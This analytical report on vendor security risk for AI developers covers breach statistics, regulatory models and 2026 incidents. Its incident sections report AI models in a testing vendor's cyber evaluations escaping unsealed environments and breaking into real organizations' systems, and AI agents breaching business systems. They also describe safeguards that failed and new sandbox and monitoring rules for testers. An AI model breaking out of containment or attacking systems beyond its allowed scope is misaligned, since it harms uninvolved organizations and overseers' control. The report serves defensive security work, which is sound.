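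A shortage of assessors like CMMC's would be manageable at this scale. If developers shared 300 vendors that needed a yearly assessment, and one lead assessor could handle 25 a year, they would need 12 lead assessors. Training 12 people to understand labelling platforms and model access is a much smaller job than finding hundreds to inspect machine shops for CMMC.

A neutral body could also collect each developer's vendor register and report only the concentrations, as DORA's supervisors can. No developer could work these out from its own records. Without naming the customers, the body might tell members that four of them used the same labelling firm, or that a third of their vendors depended on one piece of software.

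Competition law limits how far AI developers can go in jointly enforcing security standards on vendors. Developers can usually agree on a technical standard, but agreeing to boycott any vendor that fails it could expose them to a lawsuit, particularly from a small vendor that could not afford the assessment. It is safer to share the findings and let each developer decide whether to buy. This puts less pressure on vendors, because one that fails may still find a customer that overlooks the result to get the product quickly.

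### What needs law

A private buyer cannot give itself the right to triple damages, and its rewards for whistleblowers would not come with legal protection from retaliation. But the False Claims Act already covers a company that causes someone else to make a false claim, so a vendor whose lies led an AI developer to misstate its security to a US agency might be liable. The Act would not help with work the developer does for private customers, which includes most of what labelling firms see.

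The case for legislation is clearest for cloud providers, because even several developers together might not have enough bargaining power over them. DORA dealt with the same imbalance by legally requiring providers that serve banks to grant audit rights, and by sending supervisors directly to the providers. A similar law for AI could let a public inspector check how a cloud company protects model weights and give the developers that use it the findings they need.

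Whether that is justified depends on who is harmed. If a rival steals marking instructions, the loss falls mostly on the developer, which already has good reason to prevent it and can decide how much to spend. If criminals or a hostile government steal the weights of a powerful model, people with no connection to the developer or its vendor could suffer, and neither company would count that harm in full when deciding what to spend on security. A failure at a bank can likewise hurt people who never chose that bank, which is much of the reason for DORA.

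CMMC suggests that a law listing detailed controls for AI vendors could be obsolete before it took effect. The department announced the first version in 2019 and had still not made outside assessments compulsory seven years later. It was also still holding contractors to the second revision of the NIST standard after NIST had published a third. Mercor was founded, grew to a valuation of billions of dollars and suffered its breach in less than those seven years. DORA's duties to keep a register, plan an exit and admit inspectors should last longer than detailed controls, because they don't depend on which software the vendor uses.

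## Whether vendor risk management reduces breaches

A questionnaire or contract clause can do exactly what it was designed to do without making a breach any less likely. Vendor risk management reduces vendor-caused breaches only if four premises hold:

- Assessments separate safer vendors from riskier ones.
- The buyer acts on the difference.
- Risky vendors improve, or the buyer replaces them with better ones.
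- The improvement stops attacks that would otherwise have reached the buyer's data or systems.

A vendor risk program can prevent only a small share of breaches even when each step works moderately well. In a hypothetical program, assessments flag the vendors that would cause 60% of a buyer's vendor breaches, the buyer acts on half of those warnings, 60% of the vendors it presses fix the problem, and the fixes stop half of the attacks. The program would prevent 9% of the breaches (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). If the buyer had 50 vendors, each with a 2% annual chance of a breach, it would avoid about one breach every 11 years. The example leaves out vendors that improve in advance because they expect an assessment, but it shows why a buyer can't judge a program by the buyer's own breach record.

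### Why Verizon's rising figures don't settle it

The most widely quoted statistics on vendor breaches come from the telecommunications company Verizon, which publishes a yearly report based on cases from almost a hundred contributors. Verizon's *Results and Analysis*, part of the 2024 report, found that 15% of breaches involved a third party, up from 9%. Verizon (2025) put the share at 30%, and its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) put it at 48%. These figures can't establish that vendor management is failing.

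One reason is that Verizon uses "the broadest possible interpretation" of a third party. Its number includes breaches in which attackers exploited a flaw in software the victim had bought and ran itself. A company that was hacked because it hadn't updated its remote-access software would count, although no vendor had lost its data. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that Alex Pinto, who leads the research, confirmed that the number includes software vulnerabilities.

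Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 20% of breaches in Verizon's 2025 report and 31% in its 2026 report. If Verizon counted all of these as third-party breaches, the increase could explain up to about 11 of the 18 percentage points by which the third-party share rose. Dark Reading attributes the earlier rise in that share, from 9% to 15%, as much to a change in counting as to attacks, because the 2024 report widened the definition of a third-party breach. That criticism is weaker if Verizon recalculated the 9% using the wider definition, which its report implies but doesn't state.

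A single flaw in a popular product can also add many breaches to the count. Verizon's 2024 figures include many victims of the flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer tool. If attackers break into a vendor and take data belonging to 300 customers, a researcher could record one breach or 301. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) recommends counting the vendor and every affected client to avoid underestimating the risk. That makes sense for an insurer, which may have to pay each client's claim. But the count can then rise because attackers chose vendors with more customers, even if they broke into no more vendors than before.

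Companies are also using more vendors. Cyentia Institute found that the share of programs managing at least 250 vendors rose from 13.5% in 2020 to 26% in its 2024 report. If a company goes from 50 vendors with a 2% annual breach risk each to 100 vendors with a 1.5% risk each, its expected number of breaches rises from 1 to 1.5 a year, even though its average vendor has become safer.

Finally, Verizon reports third-party breaches as a share of all breaches in its dataset, and the contributors to that dataset change from year to year. The share would rise if companies got better at protecting their own systems and nothing changed at their vendors. The number of breaches in the dataset grew from just over 10,000 to more than 22,000 in two years, and the implied number of third-party breaches rose about sevenfold, from 1,500 to 10,600. Much of that increase probably comes from changes in who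 supplied the data.

The figures also lack a comparison group of similar companies that didn't assess their vendors. The closest available comparison is between industries. In the 2026 report, third parties were involved in 34% of breaches at financial firms and 32% in healthcare, where US law imposes duties concerning vendors, compared with 61% in manufacturing and 68% in retail.

The 34-point gap between the retail and financial industries is slightly encouraging for vendor rules, but exploited software flaws could explain much of it. Attackers got in through such flaws in 42% of retail breaches and 22% of financial ones, which might account for 20 of the 34 points. Verizon also warns that differences in reporting rules affect such comparisons.

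### Telling vendors apart and acting on it

There is reasonable evidence that assessments contain some information about risk. Security ratings and companies' answers to an insurance broker's questions both correlate with later incidents, though Westland found little evidence that auditors' opinions predict hacking. But most of these studies count a company's own incidents, which may not expose any customer's data.

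The buyer then has to act on the information, and many security teams lack the authority to do so. Cyentia found that 49% of programs could block a new vendor over security concerns, but only 28% could end an existing contract. The survey had 112 respondents, so the margins of error are roughly nine and eight points, respectively. It did not measure how often programs used this authority. A manager outside the security team may still end a contract on the team's advice.

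Buyers learn a lot about a vendor after signing, such as from a yearly audit report or a falling security rating. By then, most vendor risk programs can no longer remove the vendor on their own authority. They may still be able to reduce the data it receives or restrict its keys without finding a replacement.

### Whether vendors fix the weaknesses others find

Verizon's 2026 report found that only 23% of third-party organizations fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication in their cloud accounts. Half of the individual findings were resolved within a month, but about 32% never were, according to *60% Third-Party Breach Surge Demands Control Plane*, a summary of the full report by the security vendor Kiteworks. These figures are compatible because a vendor that fixes 19 of its 20 accounts still hasn't fully fixed the problem, and an attacker may need only the one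 it missed.

For weak passwords and excessive permissions, it took almost eight months to resolve half of the findings. If vendors fixed a constant share of the open findings each month, about 84% would still be open after two months (0.5^(2/8)). OpenAI gives its suppliers 60 days to fix serious flaws, so a typical vendor would have to make repairs much faster to comply.

The data doesn't show whether customer pressure speeds up repairs, because Verizon doesn't compare vendors whose customers asked them to fix a weakness with vendors that nobody asked. Researchers have tested something close to this in field experiments.

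Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, in *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, randomly chose half of 1,262 firms in six Asian countries and regions to receive warnings. In July, September and November 2017, they emailed these firms a report on how much spam their networks sent and how many phishing sites they hosted. Outgoing spam often means that criminals control some of a firm's computers. The reports compared each firm with its peers and linked to a website where anyone could look up the results.

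The researchers successfully delivered emails to 565 firms, which they compared with 565 matched firms that got no warning. They measured spam and phishing with two data sources each:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the warnings | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, first source | About 13% less | Yes |
| Spam, second source | Almost none | No |
| Phishing sites, first source | Slightly more | No |
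| Phishing sites, second source | Slightly fewer | No |

The one clear effect was larger, at about 35%, among firms that had been sending spam before the experiment. It also faded over time, as significant reductions followed the first two emails, but the third had a small effect that could have been due to chance. If warnings did nothing and the four measures were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 19% (1 − 0.95⁴), so the evidence for any improvement is fairly weak.

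Two earlier projects tested the same approach. He, Lee and colleagues (2016) ran a field experiment on several thousand US organizations, described in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume*. *Improving Internet Security Through Social Information and Social Comparison* describes a public ranking of the worst senders of spam, tested on 1,718 networks in eight countries. The researchers did not assign networks to the ranking purely at random (a quasi-experiment), so other differences between the groups could have affected the result.

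A buyer should have more influence than these researchers did. Only about 41% of the organizations that received the Asian emails opened them. A vendor would normally read a message from a major customer, and the customer can withhold work until the vendor acts. But the fading effect suggests that a yearly reminder may not be enough. The experiment also measured spam and phishing sites, so it can't show whether the firms became less likely to lose customers' data.

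### Whether the repairs stop the attacks that matter

A vendor can fix every weakness the buyer finds and still be the source of a breach, if attackers use something else. Munera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, summarizes three kinds of third-party breach that Verizon distinguishes. They call for different repairs:

| How the attacker reaches the buyer | Example | What could stop it |
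|---|---|---|
| Through a flaw in a product the buyer uses | MOVEit | Better software from the maker, and fast updates by the buyer |
| By taking data the vendor stores for the buyer | The campaign against customers of Snowflake, the data-storage company | Stronger sign-in for the vendor's staff and the buyer's own accounts, and less stored data |
| Through the vendor's connection to the buyer's network | The 2013 breach of the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor | Better security at the vendor, and a connection that reaches only what it needs |

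Vendor assessments mostly examine the vendor's practices, so they have little effect on whether a buyer updates its software or protects its logins. An attack can also combine two of these routes, as in the 2025 campaign that Munera describes. Attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an application that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used the tokens to take data from Salesforce. Even a thorough assessment of Salesforce would not have revealed the weakness at Salesloft.

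Timing also limits how many breaches patching can prevent. According to Munera, attackers used 29% of the flaws added in 2025 to the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities before the flaws were public, so prompt patching could not have prevented those first attacks. For flaws that attackers have already used, the chance of another attack roughly halves within 30 days and roughly halves again by 90 days. A vendor that takes the full 60 days that OpenAI allows to install an update is therefore exposed when the risk is highest. Shortening the deadline for these flaws would probably prevent more breaches than asking more questions about the vendor's patching policy.

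### Why assessed vendors can look worse

Comparing assessed vendors with unassessed ones tests all four premises together, but it can give the wrong answer because buyers assess the vendors they are most worried about, a problem called selection.

Suppose that, without assessments, a buyer's 200 vendors that hold sensitive data would each have a 6% annual chance of a breach, and its 800 other vendors a 1% chance. Assessing only those 200 halves their risk to 3%, which prevents six breaches a year. But a researcher who compared the two groups would find three times as many breaches per vendor among the assessed ones, and might conclude that assessments were useless or even harmful.

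Selection can also make assessments look more effective than they are. A company that assesses its vendors thoroughly probably also patches quickly and limits access, and those measures, rather than the assessments, may be preventing breaches.

Reverse causation is a further problem, because breaches lead companies to expand their programs. OpenAI began a wider review of its vendors after the Mixpanel breach, so a survey taken the following month would have recorded a company with both a recent breach and an active program. Across industries, the share of organizations reporting a third-party breach or incident rose from 9% to 23% between Cyentia's 2020 and 2024 reports, and the share calling vendor risk a growing priority rose from 63% to 90%. This could mean that the programs failed to prevent breaches, or that breaches persuaded companies to fund the programs.

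These problems affect a study that seems to support vendor assessments. Aiello's 2024 dissertation, *Prescriptive Zero Trust*, reports a correlation of −0.15 between breaches and vendor assessments, meaning that breaches were less common where assessments scored higher. Zero trust is a security approach in which a company verifies every request for access instead of trusting anyone already inside its network.

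The correlation is small. Its square is 0.0225, so differences in the assessment measure account for about 2% of the variation in breaches. A survey would need around 170 respondents for a correlation this small to be statistically significant, and Aiello compared enough controls that a few weak correlations could appear by chance.

The bigger weakness is that the survey measured how respondents ranked security controls against others in the same group. A high rank shows that someone considered vendor assessments more important than the alternatives listed, but not that the company carried them out or did them well. Ranking one control higher also pushes others down. A company with poor encryption might rank encryption first because it needs it most, which would lower the rank of other controls even if the company's practices stayed the same. Even a strong correlation with these rankings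 would therefore be weak evidence about whether assessments prevent breaches.

### When US law made health vendors responsible

A change in the law is a better test because it affects many vendors at once, whether or not their customers are worried about them. In 2013 the US Omnibus Rule made vendors that handle patients' data directly liable under federal health-privacy law. It also required contracts with these vendors to specify safeguards, with a compliance deadline of September 23 that year. Health organizations and their vendors must report breaches affecting 500 or more people, and the government publishes the reports.

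Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) used the reports from October 2009 to August 2017 to compare breaches at vendors with breaches at healthcare providers. Public concern or the spread of electronic records could affect breaches in both groups, so the researchers studied the difference in the number of breaches between them (Brookings, *Profiles in patient privacy protection*, 2017). If that difference changed after the rule, they could attribute the change to the rule. They estimated that the rule prevented 180 breaches, which could have affected nearly 18 million people.

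Ignatovski (2026), in *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches*, reached a less favourable conclusion from 6,612 reports covering 2009 to 2025. Vendors were involved in 22.1% of breaches up to 2013, 20.9% from 2014 to 2019, and 36.6% from 2020 to 2025. Ignatovski detected no reduction after the rule, but noted that the increase might have been steeper without it.

The two studies disagree partly because they cover different years. In Ignatovski's yearly figures, the vendors' share averaged 21% in 2010–2012, 19% in 2014–2017, and 24% in 2018–2019. Yaraghi and Gopal mostly studied the middle period. The drop from 21% to 19% is small enough to be due to chance.

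The estimate of prevented breaches also depends heavily on what would have happened without the rule. Ignatovski's figures give these yearly averages, leaving out 2013 as a year of transition:

| | 2010–2012 | 2014–2017 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches involving a vendor | 44 | 60 | 16, or 37% |
| Other breaches | 162 | 258 | 96, or 59% |

If vendor breaches would otherwise have risen by the same number as other breaches, the rule prevented about 79 a year, or 317 over the four years. If they would have risen by the same percentage, it prevented about nine a year, or 38 in total. This simple calculation doesn't reproduce Yaraghi and Gopal's models, but their estimate of 180 falls between the two totals. Comparing increases in number tends to show a large benefit for vendors when breaches are rising everywhere, because vendors started with far fewer. The percentage comparison seems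 more reasonable, and it suggests a small effect or none.

Neither approach can fully correct for changes in reporting, because the rule itself changed who had to report and how reports recorded a vendor's involvement. Vendors also came to hold much more patient data, so if their share of breaches stayed flat, they could have been protecting each record better.

*Patient Health Record Protection Beyond the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* also examines the rule, but compares states that have stronger privacy laws with states that rely on federal law. It finds no significant difference between the two groups in how the number of people affected per breach changed (p = 0.50). Vendors in both groups were subject to the rule, so the result is little help in judging the rule's effect on them.

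For an AI developer, this evidence is more relevant to contract terms than to questionnaires or audits, because the rule increased vendors' liability but didn't require anyone to inspect them regularly. Ignatovski suggests that direct enforcement against vendors was too limited to deter them. Contractual penalties could have the same problem if vendors don't expect to pay them.

### Bank examiners and technology vendors

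US bank regulators inspect vendors. Open Banker describes how federal examiners began visiting banks' technology providers to "kick the tires", and how this grew into formal examinations of more than 200 companies. These companies would be a good place to test whether outside inspection reduces breaches.

Research on financial institutions' vendors has found weaknesses in their security and in regulators' supervision of them, but doesn't appear to have measured whether that supervision reduces breaches. A report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2017) found that the central bank could improve its oversight of large data-processing companies, partly by enforcing an existing legal reporting requirement. *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) found that vendors often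 had greater vulnerabilities than the financial institutions they served.

Chang and colleagues compared vendors with their customers, so the result does not show that supervision failed. Their measure also came from a commercial risk model, not from counts of breaches. To judge the examinations, a researcher would have to compare examined vendors with similar unexamined ones. A researcher with access to the examiners' records could follow vendors before and after their first examination and compare them with vendors still waiting for one.

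### A study that could answer the question

A convincing study would randomly assign vendors to two groups. Every vendor would sign the buyer's usual contract and pass a basic check. In one group, buyers would also assess each vendor fully, require it to fix any problems by a deadline and stop sending it data if it missed the deadline. Random assignment deals with selection and reverse causation because neither a vendor's risk nor a past breach affects which group it is in.

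The main outcome should be a confirmed vendor-caused breach within three years, including one that began at a fourth party. People who don't know which group a vendor is in should decide which incidents count. The researchers would also have to look equally hard for breaches in both groups, since a full assessment may uncover breaches that would otherwise stay hidden, which would make the assessed vendors look worse. It would help if they planted the same number of canary tokens in the data each vendor receives.

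The study would have to be large because breaches are rare. If vendors in the comparison group have a 2% chance of a breach each year, these are the approximate numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level:

| Effect of full assessment | Vendors per group, followed for one year | Vendors per group, followed for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk, to 1% a year | 2,300 | 780 |
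| Reduces it by a quarter, to 1.5% | 10,800 | 3,700 |
| Reduces it by 9%, to 1.82% | 91,000 | 31,000 |

An AI developer with 50 vendors could not learn anything useful from its own data alone. But if 25 large buyers each contributed data on 300 different vendors, a study of all 7,500 could detect a 25% reduction in breaches over three years. It could not detect an effect as small as 9%, though a buyer might reasonably decide that an expensive program with an effect that small isn't worth keeping.

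The researchers should assign individual vendors, rather than whole buyers, to each kind of program. Breaches at the same buyer's vendors may be related, because the buyer uses the same security team and sends similar data to all of them. If the researchers assigned whole buyers with 300 vendors each, even a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes at the same buyer's vendors would roughly quadruple the number of vendors needed (1 + 299 × 0.01 ≈ 4). A vendor that serves several participating buyers should be in the same group for all of them, since repairs that one customer demands can protect the others.

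Another flaw in shared software, like the one in MOVEit, could affect hundreds of vendors in both groups in a single week and hide a real difference in their ordinary breaches, so the researchers should report results with and without such events. They should also record how much data each breach exposed, because a program that prevented many small breaches might do little to reduce total harm. In Ignatovski's data, the largest 1% of breaches accounted for 55.5% of everyone affected.

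Buyers would refuse to leave their riskiest vendors unassessed, and a bank that did so could break its regulator's rules. The study could exclude vendors with access to the most sensitive material and include only those for which buyers are unsure whether a full assessment is worth the cost. The results would apply only to these moderate-risk vendors, but these are the vendors buyers find hardest to decide about.

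The study should also record each step between an assessment and its effect on breaches. If it found no overall reduction, researchers could use these records to tell whether assessments missed the weak vendors, buyers ignored the findings, vendors didn't fix the problems, or attackers got in some other way. Buyers could also give a third group of vendors less data and more restricted keys, spending as much on this as on a full assessment. That comparison would be more useful to a developer deciding how to spend a fixed budget, but the study would need 50% more vendors.

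Two cheaper alternatives could test whether assessments reduce breaches. Many buyers have a backlog of vendors to assess and could choose the order by lottery, so that vendors still waiting would serve as a comparison group without any being permanently exempted. A buyer that fully assesses only vendors with a security rating below 700 could compare those just below the cutoff with those just above it, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Both methods would still need data from many buyers, which a cyber insurer could probably collect most easily.

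## How AI developers apply these controls

No study has measured how well vendor controls work for AI developers. The best available evidence is developers' public promises and what happened when their vendors failed in 2026.

### Public commitments on vendors

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous abilities they test for and what protections they add when they find them. These frameworks, and the government rules built on them, focus much more on model weights than on vendors, because anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

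| Commitment | Wording that bears on vendors | Whether it covers them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 version | Models must meet its security standard even in a "third-party partner's environment" | Expressly, where a partner hosts the model |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The most dangerous models need extra safeguards "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed" | By implication |
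| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Background checks on "employees and contractors" who could reach unreleased weights | Contractors expressly, vendor companies by implication |
| California's SB 53 | Protection of unreleased weights from "internal or external parties" | By implication, since a vendor could be such a party |

The source for the line from OpenAI's framework is *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI developers. The essay criticizes the framework as vague or silent about what those extra safeguards would be.

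SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers mostly decide what goes in the framework, so one could comply without writing anything specific about its vendors. The EU code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined. The code's background checks would apply to an engineer at a testing firm that holds unreleased weights, but probably not to a freelancer who only sees a model's answers.

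The wording in the table does not mention marking instructions or other training material. A vendor's duties for such material come almost entirely from private contracts such as OpenAI's Supplier Security Measures.

### The RAND levels and the December 2026 assessment

RAND's five security levels describe which attackers a developer could probably stop from stealing its model weights. At level 1, it could stop amateurs; at level 2, most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target; and at level 3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders. At level 4, it could stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies and similar institutions, and at level 5, it could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations.

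On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, which some later coverage shortened to "below". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3. Anthropic disputed the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

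The exact rating is therefore uncertain, but there is little dispute about the main conclusion. In its August risk report, Anthropic described both sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use previously unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had already estimated that leading developers were at roughly level 3.

The published accounts contain no finding about vendors. The closest is Rosen's advice, reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), that better security would require stronger supply-chain controls, isolation of systems from outside networks, and restrictions on employees' access.

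Vendors still affect the rating, because model weights are only as safe as the least secure copy. If a developer reached level 4 in its own systems but a cloud provider or testing firm held a copy at level 2, a thief would only have to defeat level 2 security. The scale also doesn't cover misuse that doesn't involve stealing the weights. Even if a developer reached level 5, outsiders could still use its model through a vendor's account, as happened to Anthropic in April.

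### Outsiders using Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic restricted it to about 50 organizations that would use it for defence. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement.

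Anthropic confirmed only part of this at the time. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the company said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarizes the other details from Bloomberg's reporting, which relied on an unnamed person and on documents Bloomberg had seen. One member of the group was reportedly a contractor for Anthropic, and the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The group had also reportedly used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers took from Mercor. If that is right, a breach at one vendor helped outsiders get in through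 another.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an incident, disclosed in Anthropic's August risk report, in which a few contractors at labelling vendors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached Anthropic's core networks. The timing fits Bloomberg's story, since April 7 to April 21 is two weeks, but The Next Web does not say they are the same incident.

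Assuming that they are the same, most of the instruments a buyer relies on could not have prevented it:

| Instrument | Could it have prevented the access? | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Only if the vendor knew that contractors could reach too much, and said so | May show that an answer was false |
| SOC 2 report | Probably not, because the contractors were entitled to some access | May show which controls nobody tested |
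| Security rating | No | None |
| Contract and NDA | Only by deterring the contractors | Grounds to dismiss them, sue or recover costs |
| Notification deadline | No | Faster response, if the vendor notices first |
| Access limited to the models each contractor's task requires | Yes, if it works as intended | Records of who used what |

Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, so a notification deadline would have helped only if the vendor had noticed it. Anthropic contained the access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is less than half a percent of the two-week exposure. An even faster response would barely have reduced the total exposure, but detecting the misuse a day after it began would have prevented most of it.

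David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. His point about the number of people is fair, but the reported leak came through a contractor rather than one of those companies.

### Fifty thousand people vetted by vendors

Anthropic's August report also disclosed a longer failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

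Anthropic had left the vetting of contractors to its vendors. It later concluded that many of the vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers, and that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one. Most contractors could also hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating fixed answers. If one contractor in 10,000 had wanted help with a weapon, five such people would have had access to the models.

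A contract term on staff screening can fail even when the vendor truthfully reports that it screens its staff. The vendor may check only identities and references, which is reasonable for ordinary office work. The developer has to specify what the screening should catch, because that depends on what the model can do, which the vendor may not know.

But Anthropic's own technical limit also failed. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no one received an alert for eleven months. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, had not treated the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. A complete register of who could access which model, and with which protections, would have given someone a reason to check.

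Anthropic then had a model search everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 chosen at random from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. The result is reassuring, but it depends on the model having flagged any concerning conversations.

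### A testing vendor shared by three developers

In August 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) linked incidents at the three developers to one vendor, Irregular, whose exercises had let models reach real organizations' systems. Anthropic has published the fullest account of its own part in the incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the failure to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew that the models had internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organizations. The two it had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins.

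Six runs is about one in 23,500, or roughly four in every 100,000 test runs. The figure is a minimum because Anthropic (2026) later reported that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. The evidence had therefore existed for about seven months before anyone looked at it.

A questionnaire would have been little use here, because Irregular and Anthropic could both have answered in good faith that the test environment was sealed. Someone had to try the connection to find out whether it was. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have checked the internet access before the tests began or monitored the logs as they ran, and wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is sensible, because blaming Irregular would not have protected the organizations that the models attacked.

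The incidents also exposed a gap in notification clauses. These usually require a vendor to warn its customer, but here the customer found the problem first. Anthropic identified the three incidents on Friday, July 24, and told Irregular on Monday, July 27. Irregular's other customers could have kept using similar environments over the weekend. When rivals share a vendor, each would benefit if every customer had to report such problems to the vendor promptly.

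Sharing information can also help. Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a test environment.

### New rules for testers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, tests should run in an isolated environment with no internet access, and someone should verify this before each evaluation. The tester should first have the model look for a way out of the environment under close supervision. The tester should also tell the model what is off limits and monitor the test with software that can stop it.

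This is the most specific public commitment on vendors by any of the four developers, and it came after the failure. In April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability work. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic said this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

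The practices don't specify who verifies that a test environment is sealed, or what happens to a tester that skips the check. They apply in full only to cyber evaluations that partners run with their own tools. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing similar rules for partners that use Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

### The October report

A less certain case followed in the autumn. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a report that AI agents had used third-party software to get into Anthropic's business systems. This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own disclosures of other incidents, and access to business systems does not imply access to model weights or customers' data.

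If the timing is accurate, it matters for contracts, because an intrusion that takes 12 hours could end 36 hours before a 48-hour notification deadline, even if the vendor noticed it at the start. As attackers get faster, documents describing last year's controls become less useful, and it becomes more valuable to restrict in advance what each piece of software can access.

### Why AI vendors are hard to control

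Vendors can grow faster than their security improves. Reliable figures are scarce, but if a vendor's workforce grew by 70% in a year, as Mercor's revenue did, and nobody left, 41% of its workers (0.7/1.7) would have joined within that year. An audit report for a period that ended a year ago would not cover any of these new workers.

By spring 2026 even Anthropic, a well-funded developer, was producing training environments (the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error) faster than it could check them. It froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems. A labelling start-up that did the same would have to stop work its customers were waiting for, and might lose the contract to a rival.

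Developers also have few substitutes for some vendors. They can usually split labelling work among several firms, though a new firm needs time to recruit experts and learn the marking instructions. Far fewer companies can build realistic hacking exercises for the most capable models. A developer can still suspend a specialist vendor when the problem is serious enough. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on July 23 and had resumed the external ones by August 31. But developers use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a long pause means either delaying the release or releasing the model with less knowledge of what it can do.

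Release deadlines put pressure on developers to start work with a vendor quickly. If a security review takes four weeks and a model is due for release in six, the manager who needs the test results will want to give the vendor access before the review ends. If the review then finds a serious weakness, the vendor already has the model, and stopping the work is more disruptive than it would have been earlier. A developer can avoid this by keeping several vendors approved in advance, or by letting a new one begin with harmless test data.

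Shared vendors make each of these problems worse. When several developers need the same specialist vendor at once, a developer that insists on a slow review may lose its place to a less demanding rival. Meta paused its work with Mercor after the March breach but OpenAI did not, so Mercor did not face the same pressure from all its customers.

### Documents and technical limits

Developers can reduce the harm a vendor could cause even when they don't know how good the vendor's security is. The four main ways to do this each leave something exposed.

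| Technical limit | What it prevents | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sending less data | Theft of anything the vendor never received | Whatever the vendor needs for its work |
| Keeping the work inside the developer's own systems | Theft of stored copies from the vendor | What a signed-in worker can read or photograph, and the developer's own mistakes |
| Short-lived access | Use of old or forgotten keys | Misuse by someone whose access the developer keeps renewing |
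| A practised cut-off | Further harm after detection | Everything that happened before detection |

In the Mythos incident, short-lived keys might not have helped much if the contractors were still employed and could obtain new ones. Restricting each key to the models needed for a task would have helped more. Cutting off access quickly, as Anthropic did, is easier if the developer has rehearsed it and has another vendor ready. After a breach at Mixpanel, OpenAI removed the analytics tool from its systems, but a cloud provider would be much harder to drop.

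Some limits conflict with the purpose of a testing firm's work. Anthropic removes safeguards so that testers can measure what a model is capable of, and restoring them would make the test safer but its results inaccurate. The developer therefore has to control the test environment instead, by isolating it and monitoring the test as it runs.

Technical limits partly replace assessments because they reduce the harm a breach can do. Suppose a vendor has a 2% annual chance of a breach that would cost the developer $100 million, for an expected loss of $2 million a year. An assessment program that makes a breach 9% less likely, as in the earlier hypothetical example, saves $180,000 a year. Sending the vendor half as much data saves $1 million a year if the harm is proportional to the data, and the assessment program then saves only $90,000 a year. A developer should therefore usually decide what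 a vendor needs before deciding how thoroughly to assess it.

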